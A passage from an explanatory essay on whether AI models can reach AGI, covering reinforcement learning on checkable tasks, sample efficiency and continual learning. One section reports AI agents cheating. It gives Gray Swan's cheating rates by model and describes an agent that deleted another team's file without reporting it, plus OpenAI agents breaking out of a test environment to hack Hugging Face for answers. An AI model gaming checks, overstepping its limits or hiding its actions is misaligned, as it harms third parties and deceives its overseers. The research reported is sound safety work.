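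### Which tasks a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives three conditions for this kind of practice. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score any attempt. A task with a good verifier can still be too inefficient. For example, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

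Patel calls a task "grindable" if it meets a stricter version of the first two conditions. A developer must be able to run a great many attempts in parallel, in identical environments that behave the same way every time. Programming qualifies easily, since a thousand agents can each have a copy of the same code with the same feature missing.

Patel's example of a task that wasn't replayable is computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications through the screen. The results are easy to check, for instance by seeing whether an ordered item arrived, yet progress was much slower than in programming and mathematics. Patel thinks an underrated reason is that a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect the bots and block them. The developer would have to build working copies of Amazon, Gmail and Slack, which took a lot of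 labour when he wrote. He also mentions that pretraining includes little good visual material, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of the context window. Either of these could explain much of the delay, even if replayability didn't matter.

By late 2026, it was hard to keep citing computer use as something that this kind of training can't reach. Shortly before Astra's release, Sam Altman said that it felt fully human-level at operating a computer, according to *奥特曼播客曝猛料*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026), who runs his own agent on Anthropic's models, called Astra "a generation ahead" at using his computer. A chief executive's remark and one customer's impression are thin evidence, and neither is a success rate.

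Patel predicted that computer use would improve quickly once models could program well enough to build the copies themselves. If OpenAI trained Astra on such copies, Astra's improvement at computer use supports his claim about replayability. If Astra improved mainly by practising other things, that counts against the claim, because a model would have mastered a task that nobody could replay for it.

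He also gives harder cases, such as building a business, winning a lawsuit or getting a candidate elected. These have clear outcomes, but the outcomes may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered. Developers are betting that practice on enough replayable tasks will carry over to work like this. By November 2026, it had not fully carried over even to ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model at that time met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

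### The comparison with expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge as rules. These programs could do well on cases their rules covered but were of little use elsewhere. In a passage that Patel quotes, Millidge says AI companies are repeating this approach on a large scale by spending billions of dollars to have doctors, PhDs and other experts write questions, answers and reasoning for models. He thinks the need for so much effort suggests that the models lack "the critical core of learning" that an AGI must have, so he expects AGI later.

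Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, installing skills in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. The first claim seems too strong, because a company that expected such a model in three years could still want to sell one with pre-trained spreadsheet skills until then.

Millidge's comparison with expert systems describes imitation well but is less apt for training against a verifier. An expert system applied the rules its specialists gave it, whereas in this kind of training experts supply questions and a way to check answers, and the model must find its own method. The model can do better than anyone's examples because a correct solution passes even if no one has thought of it before.

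The AI proofs of 2026 are the best evidence that training on checkable outcomes gives a model skills. The internal OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof had no human proof to copy, and its work passed a formal check, the strictest kind. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Experts could have taught these models many techniques, but they could not have taught them the solutions.

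It is harder to tell how much RLVR contributed, since the same models also had better pretraining and more time to think. The effect of pretraining is easiest to separate out in slightly older systems. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, so 18 months of improvement came from what the company did after pretraining.

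Millidge still has a point about breadth, because somebody has to build the tasks and the verifier for each new field. One answer is that this only takes money and time. A company can find a skill that its models lack, build an environment for it, add that to the next training run and repeat, with models doing more and more of the building. The company would then be learning new jobs, perhaps faster than a person does, even if no single model learned anything after its release. This is plausible for skills that thousands of customers want, but much less so for the rule about one client's invoices, because no developer will ever build an environment for it.

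### Passing the check without doing the task

The advantage formula treats honest and dishonest passes the same. If one of the two passing attempts in the earlier example solved the problem and the other found a file containing the answer, both get an advantage of +1.73. On very hard problems, where honest passes are rare, most passes may come from cheating, and training will then mostly teach the model to cheat.

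The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report the deletion. A verifier that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

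The table combines rates from Gray Swan's pages with rates from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
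| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary enormously, even among models from one developer, so frequent cheating doesn't look like an unavoidable result of training on rewards. But the rates describe finished models in scenarios that Gray Swan designed, and they don't measure how often the same models cheated in training. Even a low rate adds up, because a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a thousand tasks like these every day would get about eight cheats a day and would have to find them.

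Cheating is difficult to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions during a test, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, found agents solving test problems with information they were not supposed to have. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA also reports that in a study Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

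This complicates judging AGI by counting the checks a system passes. The frozen expert has its skills by assumption, but a real system with the same scores might have fewer. The only way to find out is to look at how it got those scores.

### What more practice costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much further this kind of training could go. His main evidence was two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed AIME scores rising with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the amount used for thinking about each question. A hundred times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fitted this pattern, as 10,000 times more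 training raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining than the one before. Other researchers had estimated that a model would need roughly 1,000 times more thinking to match the gain from one such step. Reinforcement learning needs about twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, so Ord estimated that matching the step would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

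Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they had been spending almost nothing on it. Going from o1 to o3 took ten times as much reinforcement learning but, on Ord's illustrative figures, raised the total cost of training by only about a tenth. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point in July 2025 and that its rivals were close. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains from reinforcement learning ended.

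Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but calls the data limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one much smaller-scale study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with an improved method as with the one DeepSeek used. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost.

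The models of late 2025 that Ord had in mind are far behind the ones that solved open problems in 2026. That doesn't refute his arithmetic, which estimates the gain from more computing power if the training method stays the same. OpenAI had also repaired its pretraining by then, according to SemiAnalysis, and it pretrained Astra on more chips than any of its earlier models, so some of the improvement came from a source that Ord's estimate leaves out. But the year's progress does count against using the million-fold figure as a forecast, since developers were free to change the method instead of scaling up the old one.

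## How much data people and models need to learn

Practice against a verifier is expensive partly because models need so much of it. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Most comparisons find people far more sample-efficient than models, but the size of the gap depends on when one starts counting a learner's data and practice.

There are three ways to count the data a learner needs. The first includes everything the learner has ever experienced. The second includes only what it needs to learn one more skill after a general education. The third includes only the examples it needs within a session, while a model's weights stay fixed. For example, a 30-year-old programmer might learn an unfamiliar programming language in a month. The first count includes all 30 years, the second includes only the month, and the third includes perhaps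 two examples of a piece of syntax she picked up. A model can need a lot of data by one count and little by another.

### Words and tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million over 18 years of waking life. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure and 200 trillion would be a million times, so his summary of "close to a million fold" is near the top of his range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong that disputes much of this comparison, lists training totals for several open models, including 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Those totals are 75,000 and 200,000 times Patel's human figure.

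Patel accepts that counting what people see, hear and touch would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The table uses 10 to 200 billion for this range. Using the rate at which the eye sends information to the brain, the LessWrong essay estimates that a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information as a 40-trillion-token corpus contains.

| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data ÷ person's data |
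|---|---|---|---|
| Words, by adulthood | 200 million | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Words and senses, by adulthood | 10 to 200 billion tokens | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50 to 20,000 |
| Output of the eyes, by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | about 1/15 |

Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the same point in the comments on the essay and extends it to people who are both deaf and blind. This is a good reason not to rely on the bottom row of the table. It doesn't show that 200 million words alone would be enough, because a blind person can still hear, touch and move around.

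None of these ratios compares learners at the same level of skill, as the definition of sample efficiency requires. A frontier model knows more law, medicine and foreign languages than any 18-year-old, but the 18-year-old can do things that the model can't. The ratio also depends on how much text developers choose to use. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, only 1,500 times Patel's human figure. Llama 4 Scout used more than a hundred times as much text as GPT-3, but that doesn't make it a hundred times worse at learning. Developers added text because it was plentiful and usually cheaper than making a model learn more from each page.

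### Driving

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

The mileage figures in the LessWrong essay allow a rough check of Patel's estimate. At 30 miles an hour, a person would cover about 2.8 million miles in 16 years of waking life. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, about 3,600 times the human total, which fits the estimate. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles, only 70 times the human total, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. If only the 20 hours of practice count, the ratios are about 17 million for Tesla and 330,000 for Waymo. Miles driven are an imperfect measure of training data, since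 a company doesn't have to train on all of them.

The essay attributes much of the difference to the computer in the car, which can hold only a small model. A small model has to make up for its size with more data. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 32 billion parameters (weights), while a human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells.

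Byrnes objects that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, but agreed that some ideas were still missing. Byrnes has the stronger argument for now, because his comparison gives the machine the same prior experience as a teenager, and nobody has shown that a machine can use that experience to learn to drive as quickly.

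### StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar program reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. According to one argument that AGI is far away, AlphaStar had 60,000 years of play and a human professional has 23, a ratio of about 2,600. The 23 years is a deliberate overestimate that assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth to age 35.

The 60,000 years are harder to justify. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe 12 agents that trained side by side for 44 days. For each agent, the training program processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so about 25,000 were new. An agent waited 0.37 seconds on average between steps. This gives

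25,000 × 0.37 seconds × 44 days of training ≈ 1,100 years of play per agent.

Even the total for all 12, about 13,300 years according to the LessWrong essay, is well short of 60,000. An earlier version that beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 needed less. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports up to 200 years of play for each agent, though that version played only one of the game's three races and had fewer restrictions.

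The figure for one agent is fairer, because the human's 23 years don't include his opponents' practice. On that basis, AlphaStar needed about 50 times as much play as the imaginary professional. But the LessWrong essay says that a real person can become competitive in well under a year of total playing time, which would make the ratio more than 1,000. The original ratio of 2,600 may therefore be roughly the right size, even though both numbers used to calculate it are too high.

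The ratio also changes with the level of skill. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes each. Vinyals and colleagues found that this alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players. The 1,100 years of practice against each other that followed raised that to more than 99.8%.

### How much a larger model could save

Larger models generally need less data to reach the same level of performance. Patel considers whether this could explain the human advantage, given that the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses and he puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a model called Chinchilla, makes it possible to calculate the saving:

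loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

The loss is the model's average error in predicting text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with *N* is the error due to limited model size, and the term with *D* is the error due to limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* as 0.3392 and *b* as 0.2849.

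Suppose a developer has already divided its computing power between size and data in the best way. The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by about 0.34% of itself and raises the data term by about 0.28% of itself. At the best division these changes cancel out, so

*a* × size term = *b* × data term.

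*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. The size term is therefore 0.2849 ÷ 0.3392 = 0.84 times the data term. If the data term is 1 unit, the two add up to 1.84 units.

Unlimited parameters would reduce the size term to zero. The data term could then rise from 1 to 1.84 units without changing the loss, and the data needed would fall by a factor of

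1.84^(1/0.2849) ≈ 8.5.

Patel says "~10" and correctly adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the original data from a chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected constants give a factor of 7.1, as do the constants in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which come from a different collection of text. A finite brain would save less. The LessWrong essay estimates that the brain has 15 times as many parameters as one of the largest models, and with that ratio the original constants give a saving of about 4.2 times. Even the full factor of 8.5 would only reduce a gap of 50,000 to about 6,000.

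The saving depends more on which model one starts with than on the formula's constants. Developers often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models cost less to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20. Most of the avoidable error in a model like Llama 3 8B comes from its small size, so adding parameters would help it more than it would help Chinchilla. For such a model, the formula gives a saving of about 80 times with the original constants and 170 times with the corrected ones. Both are well above 10 times, but still much too small to close Patel's gap.

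All these figures apply the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted five models badly. Those models had very little data for their size, which makes them the closest in the experiments to a model with unlimited parameters. They performed unusually badly, so the real saving from size alone may be smaller than 8.5.

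### What other training methods could save

The calculation assumes that the training method stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues' data term describes a model that goes through its training text about once. They urged researchers to look for methods with higher exponents.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing. With the standard method, repeating the text more or enlarging the model eventually worsened its predictions, because the model fitted the training text too closely. They prevented this by increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

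Their best combination of five models did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much data. They estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would raise this to 5.17 times. That is small compared with a 50,000-fold gap, but it came from simple changes to a method designed to save computing power rather than data. The exponent for model size also rose from Chinchilla's 0.34 to 1.02. The constants in Patel's calculation therefore apply to one way of training and could be very different for another.

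Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The formula can't show whether this is true, because it measures skill at predicting text. According to the LessWrong essay, even the language models of 2022 were better at this than people. A person who has read very little may predict the next word poorly and still be able to run a shop. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to match that person's general ability, so nobody can place the person on the curve.

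### What evolution supplied

A common defence of language models is that people have had pretraining too, over billions of years of evolution. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each. That is too little for evolution to have encoded the brain's connections one by one. Patel thinks evolution supplied something more like the learning algorithm's settings and goals.

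A short set of instructions can still greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs. The LessWrong essay gives the example of curiosity. Programs that learn video games by trial and error often fail at games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that random play almost never earns them. Agent57, which was also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari benchmark. If evolution gave people good drives of this kind, that would help explain why they learn efficiently, but developers would still have to find a substitute to make current models more efficient.

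What people learn during their lives also matters. The essay describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance of a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. The time people took to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became almost random. Most of these changes barely affected the performance of a learning program that had no prior knowledge of such objects. People seemed to learn the original game quickly because they already knew most of what they needed to play it.

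### Learning from two hours of play

EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, is evidence that a neural network can learn quickly even without such knowledge. It starts from scratch and gets about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. From this play it learns a model of how the game responds to its actions, which it uses to test moves before making them. As the model improves, the program also reanalyzes its earlier play to learn more from it. Across the games, its average score was 2.43 times the human level, and its median was 1.29 times.

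The average combines very different results across games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26. In *Asterix* it scored about 62,000, compared with 8,500 for people, but in *Private Eye* it scored 100, compared with nearly 70,000 for people. It tended to do well in games where points come often and quick reactions help, and badly in games where a player has to explore for a long time before earning anything. Prior knowledge of doors, keys and detectives would also be most useful in those slower games.

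Byrnes doubts that such programs should count as efficient. He compares them with AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself to master chess. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games and could have imagined the rest, he would still think the 40 million figure was important. A person has to stop paying attention to the world to imagine a game of chess, so imagined practice uses up part of a human lifetime.

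Which count is better depends on the purpose. Byrnes wants to know how the brain's algorithm compares with existing ones, and the imagined games should count for that comparison. An employer who wants a system to learn from a few dozen real customers will care only about the number of customers. The essay acknowledges that this kind of efficiency usually requires more computing power, and that nobody has yet built a learned model of the world broad enough to train a language model inside it.

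### The cost of one more skill

The post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's numbers but argues that the gap measures "the wrong loop". On this view, pretraining is an extremely inefficient way to produce an efficient learner, and the fair test is how that learner handles something new. The LessWrong essay gives examples from within a session. Besides picking up a new notation, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once and follow the conventions of a particular codebase, and few people could do any of these faster.

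Patel's reply is about skills that take longer to learn. Even if evolution explained why pretraining takes trillions of tokens, he says, it wouldn't explain why each further skill takes so much data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill, even for turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model attempts the same task many times.

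Patel's evidence consists mostly of job advertisements and the revenue of the companies that supply the data. These show what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs. Developers also want a product that works for millions of customers, which is a higher standard than a student has to meet to pass a course. Patel doesn't compare a person and a model that have learned the same skill to the same standard.

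One of Kim and colleagues' experiments comes closer to doing so. They took Llama 3.2 3B, which had finished its general pretraining, and trained it further on mathematical text. By repeating the text and averaging eight models, they got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual settings had produced from 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Part of the improvement came from better settings that the 73-billion-token run didn't get, but the experiment shows that a skill can be added with much less data. Even so, the efficient version used 20 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads, on all subjects, by adulthood, and the model's average score on three mathematics tests rose only from 24% to 41%. The model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but the result supports Patel's view that the inefficiency continues after pretraining.

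The two positions are compatible. A model can learn a notation from one example because it already has the concepts the notation refers to. When it lacks the underlying skill, a few examples in the context window may not be enough, in which case the developer has to change the weights, which takes far more data.

### Training once for everyone

Patel himself doubts that data inefficiency matters much for common tasks. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training, because that person could then work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The LessWrong essay argues that automation could be rapid even if models remained 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely. Once a model is trained, running another copy requires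 only computing power.

The argument depends on how often people will use the skill. Suppose a developer spends $10 million teaching a model to build financial forecasts, and each forecast saves $45 after running costs. The training pays for itself after about 220,000 forecasts, which a popular product could reach in days. If teaching the model to handle one client's monthly invoices cost the same and also saved $45 each time, the training would take more than 18,000 years to pay for itself. Making training ten times more data-efficient might cut the cost to $1 million, but paying that off would still take more than 1,800 years.

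Some skills also have too few examples to train on, whatever the budget. A company that has merged with rivals twice has only two examples of how its staff react to a merger, and a model that needs thousands of examples can't learn from them. The essay accepts that people keep an advantage on tasks that require adapting faster than a developer can train a model, unless the model can learn the task within a session.

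## What continual learning is and how models could do it

Continual learning is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills one after another while in use, without losing the earlier ones. A model that learns a task within a session normally loses what it learned when the session ends. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that earlier learning should make later learning easier. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards.

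Sample efficiency concerns how much experience a learner needs, which is separate from how long the learning lasts. Cursor Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, learns continually but with low sample efficiency. According to Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, it learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. In-context learning needs much less experience, but the model soon loses what it learned.

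Generalisation also differs from continual learning, because a system can do well on unfamiliar cases without learning anything from them. A bookkeeping model might cope with a type of invoice it never saw in training, then handle the hundredth one exactly as it handled the first. Storing facts isn't enough for continual learning either. An archive of every email a company has sent doesn't get better at negotiating with suppliers.

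### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to make a model learn on the job is to keep training it on each day's work. But a neural network's performance on old tasks can deteriorate rapidly as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kao, Jensen and colleagues note in *Natural continual learning* that people and animals can usually return to an old task with little or no loss.

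A model with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose it predicts how many days a company takes to approve an invoice. It adds one weight if the invoice is foreign and another if it is large. Both weights start at 0. The first task is large foreign invoices, which take 4 days. Both weights affect the error equally, so training raises each to 2.

The second task is small foreign invoices, which take 1 day. Only the "foreign" weight affects this prediction, so training lowers it from 2 to 1 and leaves the other weight at 2. The model now gets small foreign invoices right, but it predicts 3 days for large foreign invoices, which it used to get right.

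Weights of 1 and 3 would fit both tasks. Training would have found them if the developer had mixed the two kinds of invoice, because examples of each task would have corrected the errors caused by training on the other. Developers do this on a large scale by mixing old data with new. According to an influential theory, the brain does something similar when the hippocampus stores a memory quickly and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed with other experiences.

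Sources disagree about how severe forgetting is in large models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as being as inevitable as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites research that found larger models forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights in wider networks. Pretraining reduces forgetting further. The essay also points out that developers already train each model in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one.

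That argument is good, but it covers a handful of stages that a developer has planned and tested. Updating after every working day would mean hundreds of unplanned stages a year. A network may also lose plasticity, meaning that its earlier training makes it worse at learning anything new.

### The workplace-knowledge argument

Patel made the best-known case that AGI needs continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). In outline, the argument has three premises:

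1. Jobs depend on knowledge that is specific to one workplace.
2. A worker can get this knowledge only on the job.
3. A system that cannot keep the knowledge cannot do the job.

If AGI has to be able to do people's jobs, it needs continual learning.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to rewrite his podcast transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. When he rewrote a model's paragraphs himself and showed it the results, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

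To support the first premise, Patel also cites the common remark that new employees aren't net productive for six months or more. But new employees spend some of that time learning their profession, which the frozen expert already knows. The relevant figure is how long an experienced professional takes to become useful at a new firm, and Patel doesn't give it.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that on most useful tasks, something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back. He said that in autonomous software engineering, models couldn't match a person given three hours, which is too little time for a newcomer to learn much about a workplace. Models have since become much better at long software tasks. This weakens his objection, because as models' general skill improves, a lack of workplace knowledge is more likely to be what holds them back.

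The second premise is too strong. A lot of workplace knowledge is already written down in contracts, emails and chat logs. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, knew of nobody who had thoroughly digitised the context of their job for a model. He reports an estimate that everything on his site comes to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into 2025 context windows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that a developer could also specialise a model in stages. A legal AI company might train it first for law in general, then for one country, then for one firm, and then for one department.

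Both methods supply knowledge before the system is deployed, so they can't cover what happens afterward, such as a client changing their mind next March. The premise is therefore true of some workplace knowledge, and how much that matters will vary from job to job.

The third premise depends on whether storing information externally counts as keeping knowledge. For example, a person with a bad memory can keep a lot of information in a filing cabinet.

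### A lawyer who cannot form new memories

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a language model between sessions to people with anterograde amnesia, who retain their old memories but cannot form new ones. In the essay's description, they can hold a conversation, follow complex reasoning and even learn something within a session, but they forget it by the next day.

A tax lawyer who developed this condition at 45 could still answer a difficult question if she had all the facts in front of her, but she couldn't handle a dispute over several months without help. She would probably lose her job, but most people would still consider her generally intelligent.

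Someone who defines AGI by whole jobs can consistently accept this and say that the lawyer no longer meets the standard. But AGI then becomes a term for employability, and the argument gives no reason to think that a system without lasting memory lacks intelligence. One could also reply that the lawyer spent 45 years learning continually, so her case shows only that intelligence can outlast the ability that produced it. But this doesn't distinguish her from the frozen expert, whose skills also came from a training process that could learn.

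The lawyer example also gives a reason to doubt the third premise. People with amnesia use diaries, notebooks and whiteboards, and with a good enough case file the lawyer might still run part of the dispute. A model is much better placed to work this way. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of a 300-page book, and according to the essay, coding agents with external notes already stay coherent on knowledge tasks far better than anyone with amnesia could. The argument therefore shows that a worker's knowledge has to persist somewhere, but not that it has to be in the weights. It also leaves open how much of a job's knowledge each possible method can preserve.

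### Keeping everything in the context window

The simplest method is to never end the session. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, a model could keep six months of work in its context window.

This takes an enormous amount of memory. For every token in the window, a model stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. Patel compares the size of this cache with the size of the weights for Llama 3 70B, an older open model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

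- In context, each token takes 320 KB, or about 2.62 million bits.
- In the weights, 70 billion × 16 bits spread over 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 0.075 bits per token.
- The ratio is 2.62 million ÷ 0.075, or about 35 million to one.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of an agent that does ten tasks a day, each using 500,000 tokens. At Llama's rate, one day's work would take up 1.6 terabytes and six months' work about 200 terabytes, compared with 0.14 terabytes for the model's weights.

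The ratio compares storage space rather than useful information, and much of the cache may be redundant. Patel says several ways to shrink the cache already work, and he doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. But a large context window is useful only if the model can use all of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

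### Written notes

Notes take up far less room. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that after each task the model write both a few short memories, which stay in every future context window, and longer documentation, which it can look up. If half of a million-token window is free for memories, and ten tasks a day produce 1,000 tokens each, the space lasts 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, it lasts 500 days. When the developer releases a better model, that model gets the notes and can compress them.

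Writing good notes is hard because the model has to identify what it has learned that a fresh copy would lack. The post sketches an untested way to train this skill directly. After the model finished a task and wrote its notes, a new copy would attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones with the notes in its context window. The reward would depend on all the results, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore the notes.

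Patel's main objection to notes uses an analogy with learning the saxophone. A child normally blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. If a teacher instead sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next, who had never played before, Patel thinks nobody would learn, however good the instructions became. Notes can also leave out something important. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an optimisation it had worked out with Patel because the summary of their session didn't include the reason for it.

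In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replies to the second complaint that a programmer could put the reason in a comment beside the code. He also doubts the saxophone argument, because a teacher of language models can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as often as necessary, with millions of tokens of instructions. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone.

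The robot would play because of the program, so this doesn't show that anyone can learn the saxophone from written notes. The answer is still useful because a frozen model can save a program and run it next week. Many office procedures could be saved this way, but an editor's judgment is much harder to program.

The saxophone example also understates how useful notes can be, because the student is a beginner and notes help least when the reader lacks the skills they assume. An experienced player can make good use of the instruction "play the second phrase more quietly", and the frozen expert is experienced at every checkable skill.

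### Updating the weights

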